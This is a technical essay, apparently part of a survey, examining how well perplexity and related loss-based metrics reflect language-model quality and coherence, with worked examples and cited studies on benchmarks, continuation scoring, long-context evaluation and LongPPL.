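The lookup table had a perfect loss but the worst results. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy could keep improving after the loss stopped falling, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Among models with equal loss, the better ones tended to be in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less.

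The experiment shows that loss doesn't determine how useful a model's internal representations will be for another task. It is weaker evidence about coherence, because two autoregressive models whose probabilities for every token matched exactly would write the same text under the same decoding method, however different they were inside. The experiment used small artificial datasets because training a model to the lowest possible loss on real text wasn't feasible.

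### Predicting benchmark results

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test how useful held-out loss is on a much larger scale, but they mostly use benchmarks rather than ratings of text. Many benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or programming. A few come closer to testing coherence, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a curve of the form

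task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the models can reach, and K and κ are numbers fitted to the results. Changing the training corpus shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect, and changing the tokenizer or architecture usually had only a small one. This held even between transformers and Mamba, an architecture that works quite differently. Two models trained on the same data with the same text loss should therefore have similar task losses. If they were trained on different data, equal text loss guarantees much less.

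A lower task loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while a wrong option stays at 0.5. The loss falls by 1.1 nats, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Mamba's loss on a difficult science benchmark followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), task loss loosely followed validation loss, but accuracy on every task except HellaSwag stayed close to chance, even for models with a billion active parameters. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues point out in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) that a less accurate model can have the lower perplexity if its confidence is better calibrated.

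Across a wide range of models, lower loss usually goes with better results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Models of all sizes and from all the methods fell on a single curve relating validation loss to mean accuracy on five tasks, including HellaSwag. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relationship between loss on benchmark data and benchmark performance, within the range of its models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered versions of the data had higher mean accuracy than the baseline trained on unaltered data, which scored 41.0%. However, their ranking by loss differed slightly from their ranking by accuracy, and the benchmark scores were too noisy to settle small differences.

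*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports a clearer case in which better prediction of Arabic text didn't carry over to benchmark tasks. The models were trained on a small Arabic corpus repeated many times. Strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, lowered validation loss, but benchmark accuracy stayed close to random guessing, even when the models were ten times larger. When text in a second language was added, accuracy rose steeply with model size.

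Developers of large models face this problem when they choose between similar designs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes using small training runs to predict the best learning rate and batch size for a large one. The developers first chose the settings that gave the lowest loss on held-out training documents. As a check, they then halved the batch size and recalculated the learning rate. If the prediction was right, this change should not have helped. The new settings did significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other 48.

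The developers then ranked their models by loss and by mean benchmark score and compared the two rankings. The agreement score was 42% when they measured loss on held-out training documents, 87% on selected web documents, 93% on benchmark data and 94% on selected code. The higher scores are partly due to selection, since the developers chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. Even so, the choice of text affected the recommended learning rate, which rose by about 60% when they averaged the predictions from several of the better test sets.

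Other developers no longer rely on a single number. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes predicting each benchmark score from the losses on ten validation sets and a loss on the benchmark's answers. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that predicting benchmark accuracy accurately took more than 200 validation sets. If one number can't reliably predict an average of benchmark scores among similar models, there is little reason to expect it to rank them by coherence.

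### Instruction tuning

Most people use models that have been instruction-tuned, which means trained further on requests paired with good responses. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded responses more probable. Neither stage directly trains a model to predict ordinary documents. The original training already lowered the loss on those documents, so changing the weights for another purpose tends to raise it.

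Suppose a web page begins with "What is the capital of France?" and continues with another question, because it is a quiz. An untuned model might give this kind of continuation a probability of 0.3. After the model has been tuned to answer questions, the probability might be 0.001, which raises the loss at this point from 1.2 to 6.9 nats. But for a user who asked the question, an answer is a more coherent reply than a second question, so the change that raised perplexity on the web page also made the model better at conversation.

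The size of the effect depends on both the tuning and the test text. Perplexity may even fall on pages that resemble the tuning data, such as questions followed by answers. A rise shows that the tuned model is further from the distribution of the test documents, not that it is less coherent.

Held-out perplexity is more useful before tuning, as a rough guide to a model's potential. Pynadath and colleagues consider it a useful proxy for how well larger models could perform after fine-tuning, but for models of about 150 million parameters, which researchers usually don't tune further, they recommend evaluating generated text instead. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest some caution even with larger models, because two models with the same loss may not respond equally well to further training.

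## Scoring only the continuation of a passage

Held-out perplexity averages over every token in a document, including the first few, which a model has almost no basis for predicting. Continuation perplexity leaves the opening out of the average, so it relates more closely to coherence: every scored token follows a passage it should fit. The meaning of the score depends on who wrote the continuation and which model scores it.

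### How the two scores are related

Let o be an opening of m tokens and c a continuation of n tokens. By the chain rule,

P(o, c) = P(o) × P(c | o)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log loss of the whole text is the loss of the opening plus the loss of the continuation given the opening. Dividing by the number of tokens gives

ln(whole perplexity) = [m × ln(opening perplexity) + n × ln(continuation perplexity)] / (m + n)

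The log perplexity of the whole passage is the mean of the log perplexities of the opening and the continuation, weighted by their lengths in tokens. This is exact as long as the boundary falls between two tokens. If the opening stops partway through a string that the tokenizer would treat as one token, joining the two texts changes the tokens, and the equality no longer holds.

Two models can swap places depending on which score we use. Here both have the same tokenizer and score the same passage:

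| | Average loss, opening (60 tokens) | Average loss, continuation (40 tokens) | Whole perplexity | Continuation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 36.6 | 20.1 |
| Model B | 3.7 | 3.2 | 33.1 | 24.5 |

Model B scores better on the whole passage because it predicts the opening better, and the opening has more tokens than the continuation. Model A predicts the continuation better. If the averages stayed the same and the continuation were longer than 90 tokens, model A would score better on both the whole passage and the continuation.

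The same problem arises outside language. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (Xu, 2026) considers models that generate rows of a table, each with d background variables and one outcome. The outcome accounts for only 1/(d + 1) of the terms in the loss, so a model that predicts the background variables well can have a low total loss even if it predicts the outcome poorly.

### Scoring what a person wrote next

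The simplest use of continuation perplexity is to score the human text that followed the opening. A lower score shows that the model's predictions are closer to what people write after a human opening. Cao and Vempala's limit on a judge who reads a human opening and then a few more tokens applies here. Researchers working on latent-variable models have also compared architectures this way.

The score on a single passage is weak evidence about a model, because the passage could have continued sensibly in many ways and the model may have given another of them a higher probability. Averaging over many passages deals with that problem. But the model still predicts each token from the passage's real text rather than from its own output (teacher forcing), so the score doesn't show what continuation the model would generate.

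### Choosing between endings

If the same opening has several possible endings, an evaluator can check whether the model gives the right one the highest probability. This turns perplexity into a test with right and wrong answers. Researchers have used such tests to look for something closer to understanding than average prediction.

Denis Paperno and colleagues released LAMBADA in 2016 to test whether models can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. They kept only passages whose last word people could guess after reading the whole passage but not after reading the final sentence alone. A model that uses only the last few words should therefore fail, and none of the standard language models they tried got more than 1% right. GPT-2 reached 53% in 2019, with a perplexity of 8.6 on the final words. Its developers noticed that many of its wrong answers could continue the sentence but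 not end it. They added a crude filter against such words, which raised accuracy to 63%.

A model can do well on LAMBADA without following the story. In 2017 Zewei Chu and colleagues raised the best accuracy from 7.3% to 49% using models that could only pick a word from the passage. These models were good at selecting the right name from a dialogue but poor at items that needed outside knowledge.

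The Story Cloze Test (2016), by Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues, gives four sentences of an everyday story and two possible endings, one right and one wrong. It tests coherence less directly than it appears to, because people wrote the wrong endings on request and in a different style from the right ones. Roy Schwartz and colleagues found in 2017 that a simple classifier could use this difference in style to choose correctly 72% of the time without reading the story.

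Rowan Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag, the benchmark of plausible endings, to try to remove such clues. They had a language model write the wrong endings and kept those that a classifier could not easily tell from real ones. In 2019, people scored above 95% and the best models scored below 48%. GPT-4 reached 95% in 2023, so the test no longer separates the leading models.

These tests show whether a model gives one ending a higher probability than a few alternatives. A model could pass and still give most of its probability to another ending that makes no sense, because the test compares only the endings it includes.

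### Correcting for length and for stock phrases

The raw probability of an ending is a poor basis for choosing, since every extra token lowers it. Consider the opening *Maria left her umbrella on the train. Outside the station it was pouring.* Here are three endings, with invented losses in nats:

| Ending | Tokens | Total loss after the opening | Average loss | Total loss without the opening | Gain from the opening |
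|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was drenched within minutes. | 6 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 25.2 | 12.0 |
| She went home. | 4 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| It was the best day of her life. | 9 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 0.9 |

*She went home* has the lowest total loss because it is short. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that advantage but favors stock phrases, whose remaining words add almost no loss once the phrase has begun. *It was the best day of her life* therefore has the lowest average loss. Dividing by characters or bytes makes the choice depend less on the tokenizer but still favors stock phrases.

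The last column subtracts the loss after the opening from the loss without it:

gain = ln P(c | o) − ln P(c)

Common words, familiar phrases and anything else that makes an ending predictable in any setting raise both terms and largely cancel, leaving the effect of the opening. By the chain rule, the gain also equals ln P(o | c) − ln P(o). Since ln P(o) is the same for every ending, the ending with the largest gain is the one that would make the opening most probable. For example, an opening about rain and a lost umbrella is more probable given an ending in which the character gets drenched than given one in which she has the best day of her life.

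Schwartz and colleagues used this ratio in their system for the Story Cloze Test. The ratio alone chose correctly 68% of the time, less often than the style classifier, and the two together reached 75%. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it divided scores by length on most multiple-choice benchmarks, but correcting for the ending's own probability worked better on three of them. It measured that probability after the word "Answer", a neutral context, instead of after an empty one. Some neutral context is needed because a model given no context treats the ending as the start of a document, where *She was drenched* would be odd for reasons unrelated to the story.

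The gain measures how much the opening helps the model predict the ending, so an ending can have a large gain without making sense. *She opened her umbrella* contradicts the story, since the umbrella is on the train. But the opening mentions an umbrella and rain, which both make the word *umbrella* much more probable, so this ending might easily gain 7 nats, more than the sensible *She went home*. An ending that simply repeated *Maria left her umbrella on the train* might gain 28 nats, with its loss falling from 32 nats to 4. A large gain is good evidence that the two texts are connected, but the connection may only be shared topic words or repetition.

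### How long the opening and continuation should be

Studies differ widely in how much text they supply and how much they score. A longer opening usually lowers the perplexity of a human continuation, because the model has more to predict from. Extra context can never raise a perfect predictor's expected loss, but a real model may use distant context badly. The reduction is largest for the first few tokens of the continuation. When the model predicts the hundredth token, it already has the previous 99 tokens of the continuation, which are closer and often more informative than the opening.

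We can put a limit on how much the opening contributes. Let P(c) be the probability of the continuation averaged over every opening of that length that the model might see. The actual opening is one of them, so

P(c) ≥ P(o) × P(c | o)

and rearranging gives

ln P(c | o) − ln P(c) ≤ −ln P(o)

An opening can reduce the continuation's total log loss by at most the opening's own log loss. An opening of 32 tokens at 3 nats each has a loss of 96 nats, so it can lower the average loss per token by at most 0.75 nats for a 128-token continuation and 0.375 nats for a 256-token one. In practice, evaluators score the continuation with no context, which only approximates the average over openings. The longer the continuation, the more its perplexity reflects how well its tokens can be predicted from earlier tokens in the continuation itself.

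Length also affects comparisons between texts. Generated continuations often stop early, and a short one has a larger share of its tokens near the start, where there is little context. Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, avoids this by scoring exactly the first 64 or the first 128 tokens. This reduces the sample, since only 40 of his 50 prompts had continuations that were all at least 64 tokens long, and only 23 had continuations that were all at least 128. The cutoff also affected how well one of his scores, based on how much predictability and repetition varied over a text, matched human quality ratings. On the same texts, the correlation was 0.14 higher at 128 tokens than at 64.

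### When a model wrote the continuation

The continuations discussed so far were fixed in advance. Researchers also compute the perplexity of continuations that a model has written, but perplexity then means something different.

Suppose first that the same model does the writing and the scoring. If it samples from its probabilities q without any adjustment, the expected loss of its continuations is

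−Σ q(c | o) ln q(c | o)

which is the entropy of the model's own distribution. The human distribution p has dropped out. Self-scored continuation perplexity therefore shows how widely the model spreads its probability, or loosely how sure it is of what to write. A model that met every opening with the same endlessly repeated sentence would have a perplexity of 1. If the decoding method favours probable tokens, the score falls further without any change to the model.

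The self-score is still useful when compared with the score on human continuations. If a model matched p exactly, its expected log loss under plain sampling would be the same on its own continuations as on human ones. A clear difference therefore proves that the model doesn't match p, although a model that doesn't match p can also get equal scores.

Using a separate scorer s makes models with different probabilities comparable, and no model scores its own output. The expected loss is then H(q) + KL(q‖s), where q is the model's distribution over continuations of the opening and s is the scorer's. The score is low if the scorer assigns the continuations high probability, but little variety also lowers it, so a model whose output has collapsed can get a very low score.

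Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave models 128-token openings from web pages and had them write 128 more. Perplexity from a separate scorer favoured greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but their own measure placed greedy decoding further from human text than ordinary sampling. In another test, on eight combinations of GPT-2 model and decoding method, the perplexity ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with a ranking from existing human judgements of which texts made sense. Perplexity from a separate scorer can thus be informative about some sets of systems and misleading about others. Hayakawa (2026), in *From Truncation to Commitment*, reports that continuation metrics can also rank the settings of a diffusion language model differently from generative perplexity, which scores the whole generated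 text.

### A metric called coherence

One version of this score has a name that promises a great deal. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, introduced a "coherence" metric for generated text, defined as

coherence = (1/n) × Σ ln P(cᵢ | o, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

where the probabilities come from OPT, a family of language models from Meta. This is the average log loss of the continuation with its sign reversed, so continuation perplexity is exp(−coherence). Su and Collier justified it by pointing to the success of likelihood in tests such as HellaSwag. If a model can pick the right ending by its probability, the argument goes, then probability should also show how well a generated text fits its opening.

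The argument is missing a step. In a test of endings, the candidates are fixed and someone has made sure that one is right. But a generated continuation may come from a procedure that searches for probable text, and such a procedure can raise the score without writing anything sensible.

Su and Collier's own results show this happening. They had GPT-2 continue openings of up to 40 tokens using six decoding methods. Beam search, like greedy search, looks for highly probable text, while typical, top-k and nucleus sampling each draw at random from a restricted set of tokens. Contrastive search, the method they were advocating, chooses among the few most probable tokens but penalises any that resemble earlier ones too closely. Diversity in the table is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are not repeats:

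| Decoding method | "Coherence" | As a perplexity | Diversity | Raters preferred it to contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.46 | 1.6 | 4.0% | not tested |
| Greedy search | −0.58 | 1.8 | 5.4% | not tested |
| Contrastive search | −1.52 | 4.6 | 92.5% | |
| Typical sampling | −2.20 | 9.0 | 88.0% | 13.5% |
| Top-k sampling | −2.35 | 10.5 | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Nucleus sampling | −2.88 | 17.8 | 93.6% | 20.3% |

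The two highest scores went to text that kept repeating itself. In one example, beam search wrote the same sentence about the basketball player Kobe Bryant five times. Su and Collier attributed the high scores to repetition, but kept the metric's name and still treated higher scores as better. The ranking was the same with OPT models of 125 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so scoring with a larger model from the same family didn't fix the problem.

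At 3 nats per token, a 40-token opening has a loss of 120 nats, which is the most it can add to a continuation's total score. The greedy continuations averaged 147 tokens, so the opening can have raised their score by at most about 0.8 nats per token, but they scored 2.3 higher than the nucleus samples. Unless the openings made the nucleus samples much harder to predict, most of that difference comes from how predictable each continuation was on its own.

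The metric has some merit when the text is not too repetitive. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022), contrastive search scored higher than contrastive decoding, which compares the probabilities of a large and a small model. Raters preferred contrastive search in 65% to 69% of comparisons on news, Wikipedia and stories. Earlier work cited in the paper found that raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus and typical sampling, which score lower still. The order by preference matches the order by score. But the human comparisons again did not include greedy search, which had the best score in all three domains and a diversity below 4%.

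Even among the methods that don't loop, the scores only partly agree with raters' judgments. In the table above, typical sampling scores best of the three, followed by top-k and then nucleus sampling. When raters compared each method with contrastive search, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then typical sampling. This comparison is indirect because raters never saw the three methods side by side, and they were judging fluency and interest as well as coherence.

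A few months before the metric appeared, Su had used almost the same quantity with a better rule for interpreting it. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) computed the perplexity of continuations given 32-token openings from Wikipedia and called it "gen-ppl". They wrote that the best method's gen-ppl should be close to that of human text, because a high value means an unlikely continuation and a low one means repetitive loops. They also had people rate the texts for coherence. The rows below are for GPT-2 after three kinds of further training: standard, unlikelihood (which discourages repetition) and contrastive (which keeps the model's representations of different tokens apart).

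| Source of the continuation | Continuation perplexity | Human rating of coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, contrastive search | 9.9 | 2.78 |
| Contrastive training, contrastive search | 18.3 | 3.25 |
| Human | 24.0 | 3.70 |
| Unlikelihood training, contrastive search | 43.6 | 2.76 |
| Contrastive training, nucleus sampling | 47.2 | 2.96 |
| Standard training, nucleus sampling | 49.7 | 2.92 |
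| Unlikelihood training, nucleus sampling | 72.0 | 2.59 |

Ratings are highest at the human perplexity and lower on both sides of it. Under the later rule, the first row would count as the most coherent text in the table, well ahead of the human writing. The contrastively trained model was the scorer, so it scored its own text in two of the rows, but Su and colleagues got similar results with the other two models as scorers. Seven rows from one small model are not much evidence about the shape of the curve, but they do show that a lower perplexity doesn't always mean more coherent text.

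The same paper used the name coherence for a different metric, the similarity between numerical representations of the opening and the continuation. Human text scored highest on it. Later authors have mixed up the two metrics. *GUARD* (2025) uses the OPT formula but credits it to the paper that measured similarity, while *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) credits it to Su and Xu, who credit Su and Collier.

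The name has also influenced how people describe the metric. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* that it "rewards logical flow". They list it as a separate criterion from generation perplexity, although the two would carry the same information if computed with the same scorer and context. Their combined score, Q\*Text, penalises extreme values of each ingredient, which avoids the worst problem. A continuation that cycled through the battalions of a regiment scored 0.02 out of 100, the same as near-gibberish, while the human text scored 87. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025), the OPT formula appears in the same appendix as the instructions to human raters. The instructions define coherence as a consistent thread running through the text, as opposed to a collection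 of jumbled topics, but the formula does not test for such a thread.

By 2026 Garcés Arias was describing the metric as a measure of predictability and using it as a proxy for coherence, though he noted that properties such as logical consistency go beyond predictability. He measured how closely the running average of log probability in 250 machine continuations followed the pattern in human ones, and compared this with quality ratings. The correlation was 0.15, against 0.54 for the same comparison using diversity. Two people, who agreed only moderately, rated overall quality, so the result doesn't show how well the metric would track ratings of coherence alone. "Predictability" would be a more accurate name for the metric unless someone shows that it tracks those ratings.

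## What averaging over tokens hides

A text can become incoherent at only a few tokens. Suppose the first page of a story mentions that Anna has a brother, Tomas, and ten tokens in a later passage of 1,000 are predictable only to a reader who knows this. One model has an average loss of 3 nats on the passage, so its perplexity is 20.1. A second model can't use the first page. Its loss is 4 nats higher on each of the ten tokens, so it gives each about 1/55 of the probability that the first model does, and its loss on the other tokens is the same. Its total loss is therefore 40 nats higher, which raises the average to 3.04 nats and the perplexity to 20.9.

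A small improvement elsewhere can hide this difference. If the second model's loss is 0.05 nats lower on each of the other 990 tokens, its total loss falls by 49.5 nats and its perplexity falls to 19.9, which is better than the first model's even though the second model has lost track of Tomas. Lowering the loss on a token by 0.05 nats means giving it about 5% more probability, which slightly better prediction of punctuation and stock phrases might achieve.

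How often this happens with real models and real text depends on how many tokens need distant context, and how badly they need it.

### How much distant text models use

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before transformers, in the normal way, then cut off, shuffled or replaced parts of its context at test time. Keeping only the last 150 tokens of news text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia text, raised perplexity by about 1% compared with supplying the full preceding text. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing them with unrelated words did. The network seemed to retain the topic of the distant text but not who did what to whom. Predictions of determiners such as *the* depended only on the last ten tokens, while predictions of infrequent words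 depended on more than 200.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) ran similar tests on two transformers that accepted 8,000 tokens, using books published before 1919. Perplexity stopped improving once the models had about 2,000 tokens of context. The Routing Transformer, which can select distant tokens by their content, had lower perplexity than the Local Transformer, which uses only nearby ones. But the gap was about the same at every context length, so most of the advantage came from predicting better from nearby text.

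Some tokens did benefit from longer context, even though the average stayed flat. The Routing Transformer's perplexity on words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept falling until the context reached its full length. In one novel, the model predicted the number in the heading "Chapter V" from the heading "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens earlier. When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later number rose by more than 10, which adds only about 0.01 to the average loss over 1,000 tokens.

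Sun and colleagues also had the models choose the true next 128 tokens of a book from six candidates, with the other five taken from elsewhere in the same book. This task comes closer to testing whether a model follows a story. Context beyond 2,000 tokens didn't improve their accuracy, and the two models did almost equally badly despite their difference in perplexity.

Newer models make more use of distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that the perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens, and it always helped more tokens than it hurt. These counts do not rule out much larger gains on a few tokens, because they treat a gain of 0.001 nats the same as a gain of 4. Random fluctuation alone would also produce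 small gains on about half the tokens.

Most predictions still need little context. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) reports that the last 32 to 96 tokens are enough to predict the next token confidently and correctly in about 80% to 90% of cases.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect small average gains. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how models use long prompts, cites a theorem by Vatsal Sharan and colleagues on sequences whose past carries only a limited amount of information about their future. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let h(k) be the lowest possible expected loss on a token given the k tokens before it, and let h be the lowest with an unlimited past. Now predict a stretch of text without its past. The first token has no context and costs h(0) − h more than it would with the full past, the second costs h(1) − h more, and so on. These extra costs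 add up to I, the total information that the past carries about the future:

[h(0) − h] + [h(1) − h] + [h(2) − h] + … = I

More context never hurts a perfect predictor, so the terms never increase. The first k + 1 terms are therefore each at least h(k) − h, which gives

h(k) − h ≤ I / (k + 1)

If I is 200 nats, text more than 2,000 tokens back can lower the average loss by at most 0.1 nats per token. The argument requires the statistics of the text to be the same throughout and I to be finite. A long novel may meet neither condition, since a longer past may keep adding new information about what follows.

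### Low perplexity when the distant text is out of reach

If distant text contributes so little to the average, a model should be able to score well without using it. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which could take in only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for far longer texts. Among the long-context models, perplexity didn't correspond to performance on most of the practical tasks, which included answering questions and summarising.

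*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this more directly. Most transformers encode a token's position by rotating its internal vectors through angles that depend on the position. In texts longer than those used in training, the angles fall outside the range used in training and predictions deteriorate sharply. YaRN, a popular remedy, slows some of the rotations to keep the angles within that range.

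Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN, without further training, on texts up to twice the training length. They compared it with a crude baseline that cut each text down to the training length. Perplexity stayed steady under both methods, but both failed to retrieve a fact placed far from the question about it. The baseline could not retrieve the fact because it had deleted that part of the text, yet the deletion did not show in its perplexity.

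Gelberg and colleagues attribute YaRN's failure to which rotations it changes. It barely changes the fast rotations, which the model uses mainly to track relative positions, such as which token came just before. It compresses the slow ones, which the model uses to match tokens by content, and the distortion grows with distance. As a result, the model can no longer search distant text, though it can still make local predictions.

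A large fall in perplexity can also be misleading. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama 2 on an arithmetic task with a related method of rescaling positions. At a context length of 16,384 tokens, the method reduced perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. The researchers warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model can reason over a text that long.

### Scoring only the tokens that need the context

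One response is to stop averaging over tokens that any model could predict from nearby text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, developed this idea from LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number in a long list. The expected answer is a full sentence that mostly repeats the question, and only the number has to come from the list. As the prompts grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked the models' accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence was almost unrelated to it.

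In ordinary text, nobody has marked which tokens depend on something far back. Fang and colleagues therefore use a strong separate model, the evaluator, to find them. It scores each token twice, once with the full context and once with only a short stretch of recent text, and the long-short difference is

LSD = ln P(token | long context) − ln P(token | short context)

This is the same quantity as the gain from an opening, calculated for one token instead of a whole ending. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

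LSD > 2 and ln P(token | long context) > −2

The distant text must make the token more than 7.4 times as likely and raise its probability above 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full context. On LongEval, where the right tokens are known, the long-short difference alone separated them from the others with 85.6% accuracy. Using both conditions raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

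LongPPL is then the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens only, with the full context supplied:

LongPPL = exp(average log loss over the key tokens)

Suppose the ten tokens about Tomas are the key tokens. The first model's average loss on them is 1 nat, so its LongPPL is 2.7. The second model's average loss on them is 5 nats, so its LongPPL is 148. Predicting the other 990 tokens better would not lower that score.

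Fang and colleagues calculated both measures for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with 4,096 tokens as the short context. They compared the results with scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation near −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores:

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
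|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.27 | −0.84 |

Another table in the same paper gives slightly different correlations for ordinary perplexity (−0.11, 0.31 and 0.33), which are just as weak. The evaluator for these results had 72 billion parameters, but one with 8 billion worked about as well. The evaluator needs to handle long texts well. When each model selected its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguished the better models from the worse ones.

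The sample was only nine models, from several families with different tokenizers. Their ordinary per-token perplexities were therefore not strictly comparable, which may partly explain the lack of correlation.

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by training 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same tokenizer and the same data in the same order, varying only details of the architecture. They measured each model's perplexity on 11 held-out sets, then gave every model the same further training on long texts. After that training, scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles accounted for 39% of the variance in these scores, the most of any held-out set. Sets of academic text and code accounted for between 1% and 20%. Training loss at the end of the long-text stage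 accounted for only 6%.

LongPPL, by contrast, correlated closely with both HELMET and RULER. The models were nearly identical on short texts, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation with perplexity. But developers often have to choose between designs this similar, and ordinary perplexity would have been a poor basis for choosing among these.

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 with extra weight on tokens that were easier to predict with the long context. After 200 steps on books, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than a correlation that these tokens matter for retrieval, but the LongBench score rose only from 26.9 to 28.2, and some other settings showed no gain.

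Other researchers now use LongPPL to plan training. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured it for 109 combinations of model size and amounts of short-text and long-text training. They used the collection of government reports in which Fang and colleagues had found that distant text strongly affected fewer than 10% of the tokens. A formula fitted to smaller models predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for larger ones with an average error below 2%. Scores on RULER rose as long-text training continued.

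With so few tokens in the average, the measure can be unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that estimates sometimes jumped to extremely large values on texts with fewer than ten key tokens, and excludes those texts. LongPPL also has no advantage on short texts. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied two versions of it to short chains of reasoning, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

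This work has helped change opinion on perplexity for long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies in which perplexity did not correlate with comprehension, but credits Fang and colleagues and one other group with re-establishing it as a useful indicator.

Coherence requires a model to use what came much earlier in a text, and LongPPL is a better guide to this ability than ordinary perplexity. It doesn't show that a model will use the ability when it writes, since the benchmarks mostly test finding information and answering questions, and humans wrote the scored text. A key token may also just be a rare name to copy. And LongPPL leaves out a token that depends on an earlier event if the evaluator doesn't detect the dependence.

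### A wrong copy at almost the same perplexity

In practice, a better model might make fewer of the mistakes that averaging hides. Veličković and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that is confident on one long input must make such a mistake on another. In their task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and must then reproduce the string exactly.

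The proof assumes an autoregressive transformer whose position encoding meets a technical condition called compactness, as most common encodings do. The model always outputs the more probable bit. It can copy one particular string correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin. No bit gets a probability of zero, so every loss is finite.

The argument relies mainly on a 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs have the same length and last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model's predictions for them are almost the same. Suppose the model copies a string α of thousands of bits, giving each correct bit a clearly higher probability than the alternative. Flipping one bit of α to get β changes such a small fraction of the input that the predictions barely change. The bits of α therefore remain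 the most probable, and the model outputs α when it should output β.

The copy is wrong at the flipped bit, and the loss there may be large but is finite. Averaging divides that loss by the length of the string, and all the other losses are almost the same as before. The difference between the two average losses can therefore shrink below any chosen value as the strings get longer.

Suppose the model gives every correct bit of a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.999, for a loss of 0.001 nats each. After one bit is flipped, the model gives that bit's correct value a probability of only 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 nats. The average loss rises from 0.001 to 0.0079 nats, and perplexity from 1.001 to 1.008. Training minimises the same kind of average, and Veličković and colleagues show that if the loss on α approaches zero, the training signal from β vanishes too.

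Their perplexity differs slightly from the usual one because each prediction follows the model's own earlier output instead of the correct bits. With teacher forcing, the proof would need only a small change. The theorem would not apply just after the flipped bit, because the two inputs would end in different symbols, but this would add only one more finite loss, which would become negligible in the average in the same way.

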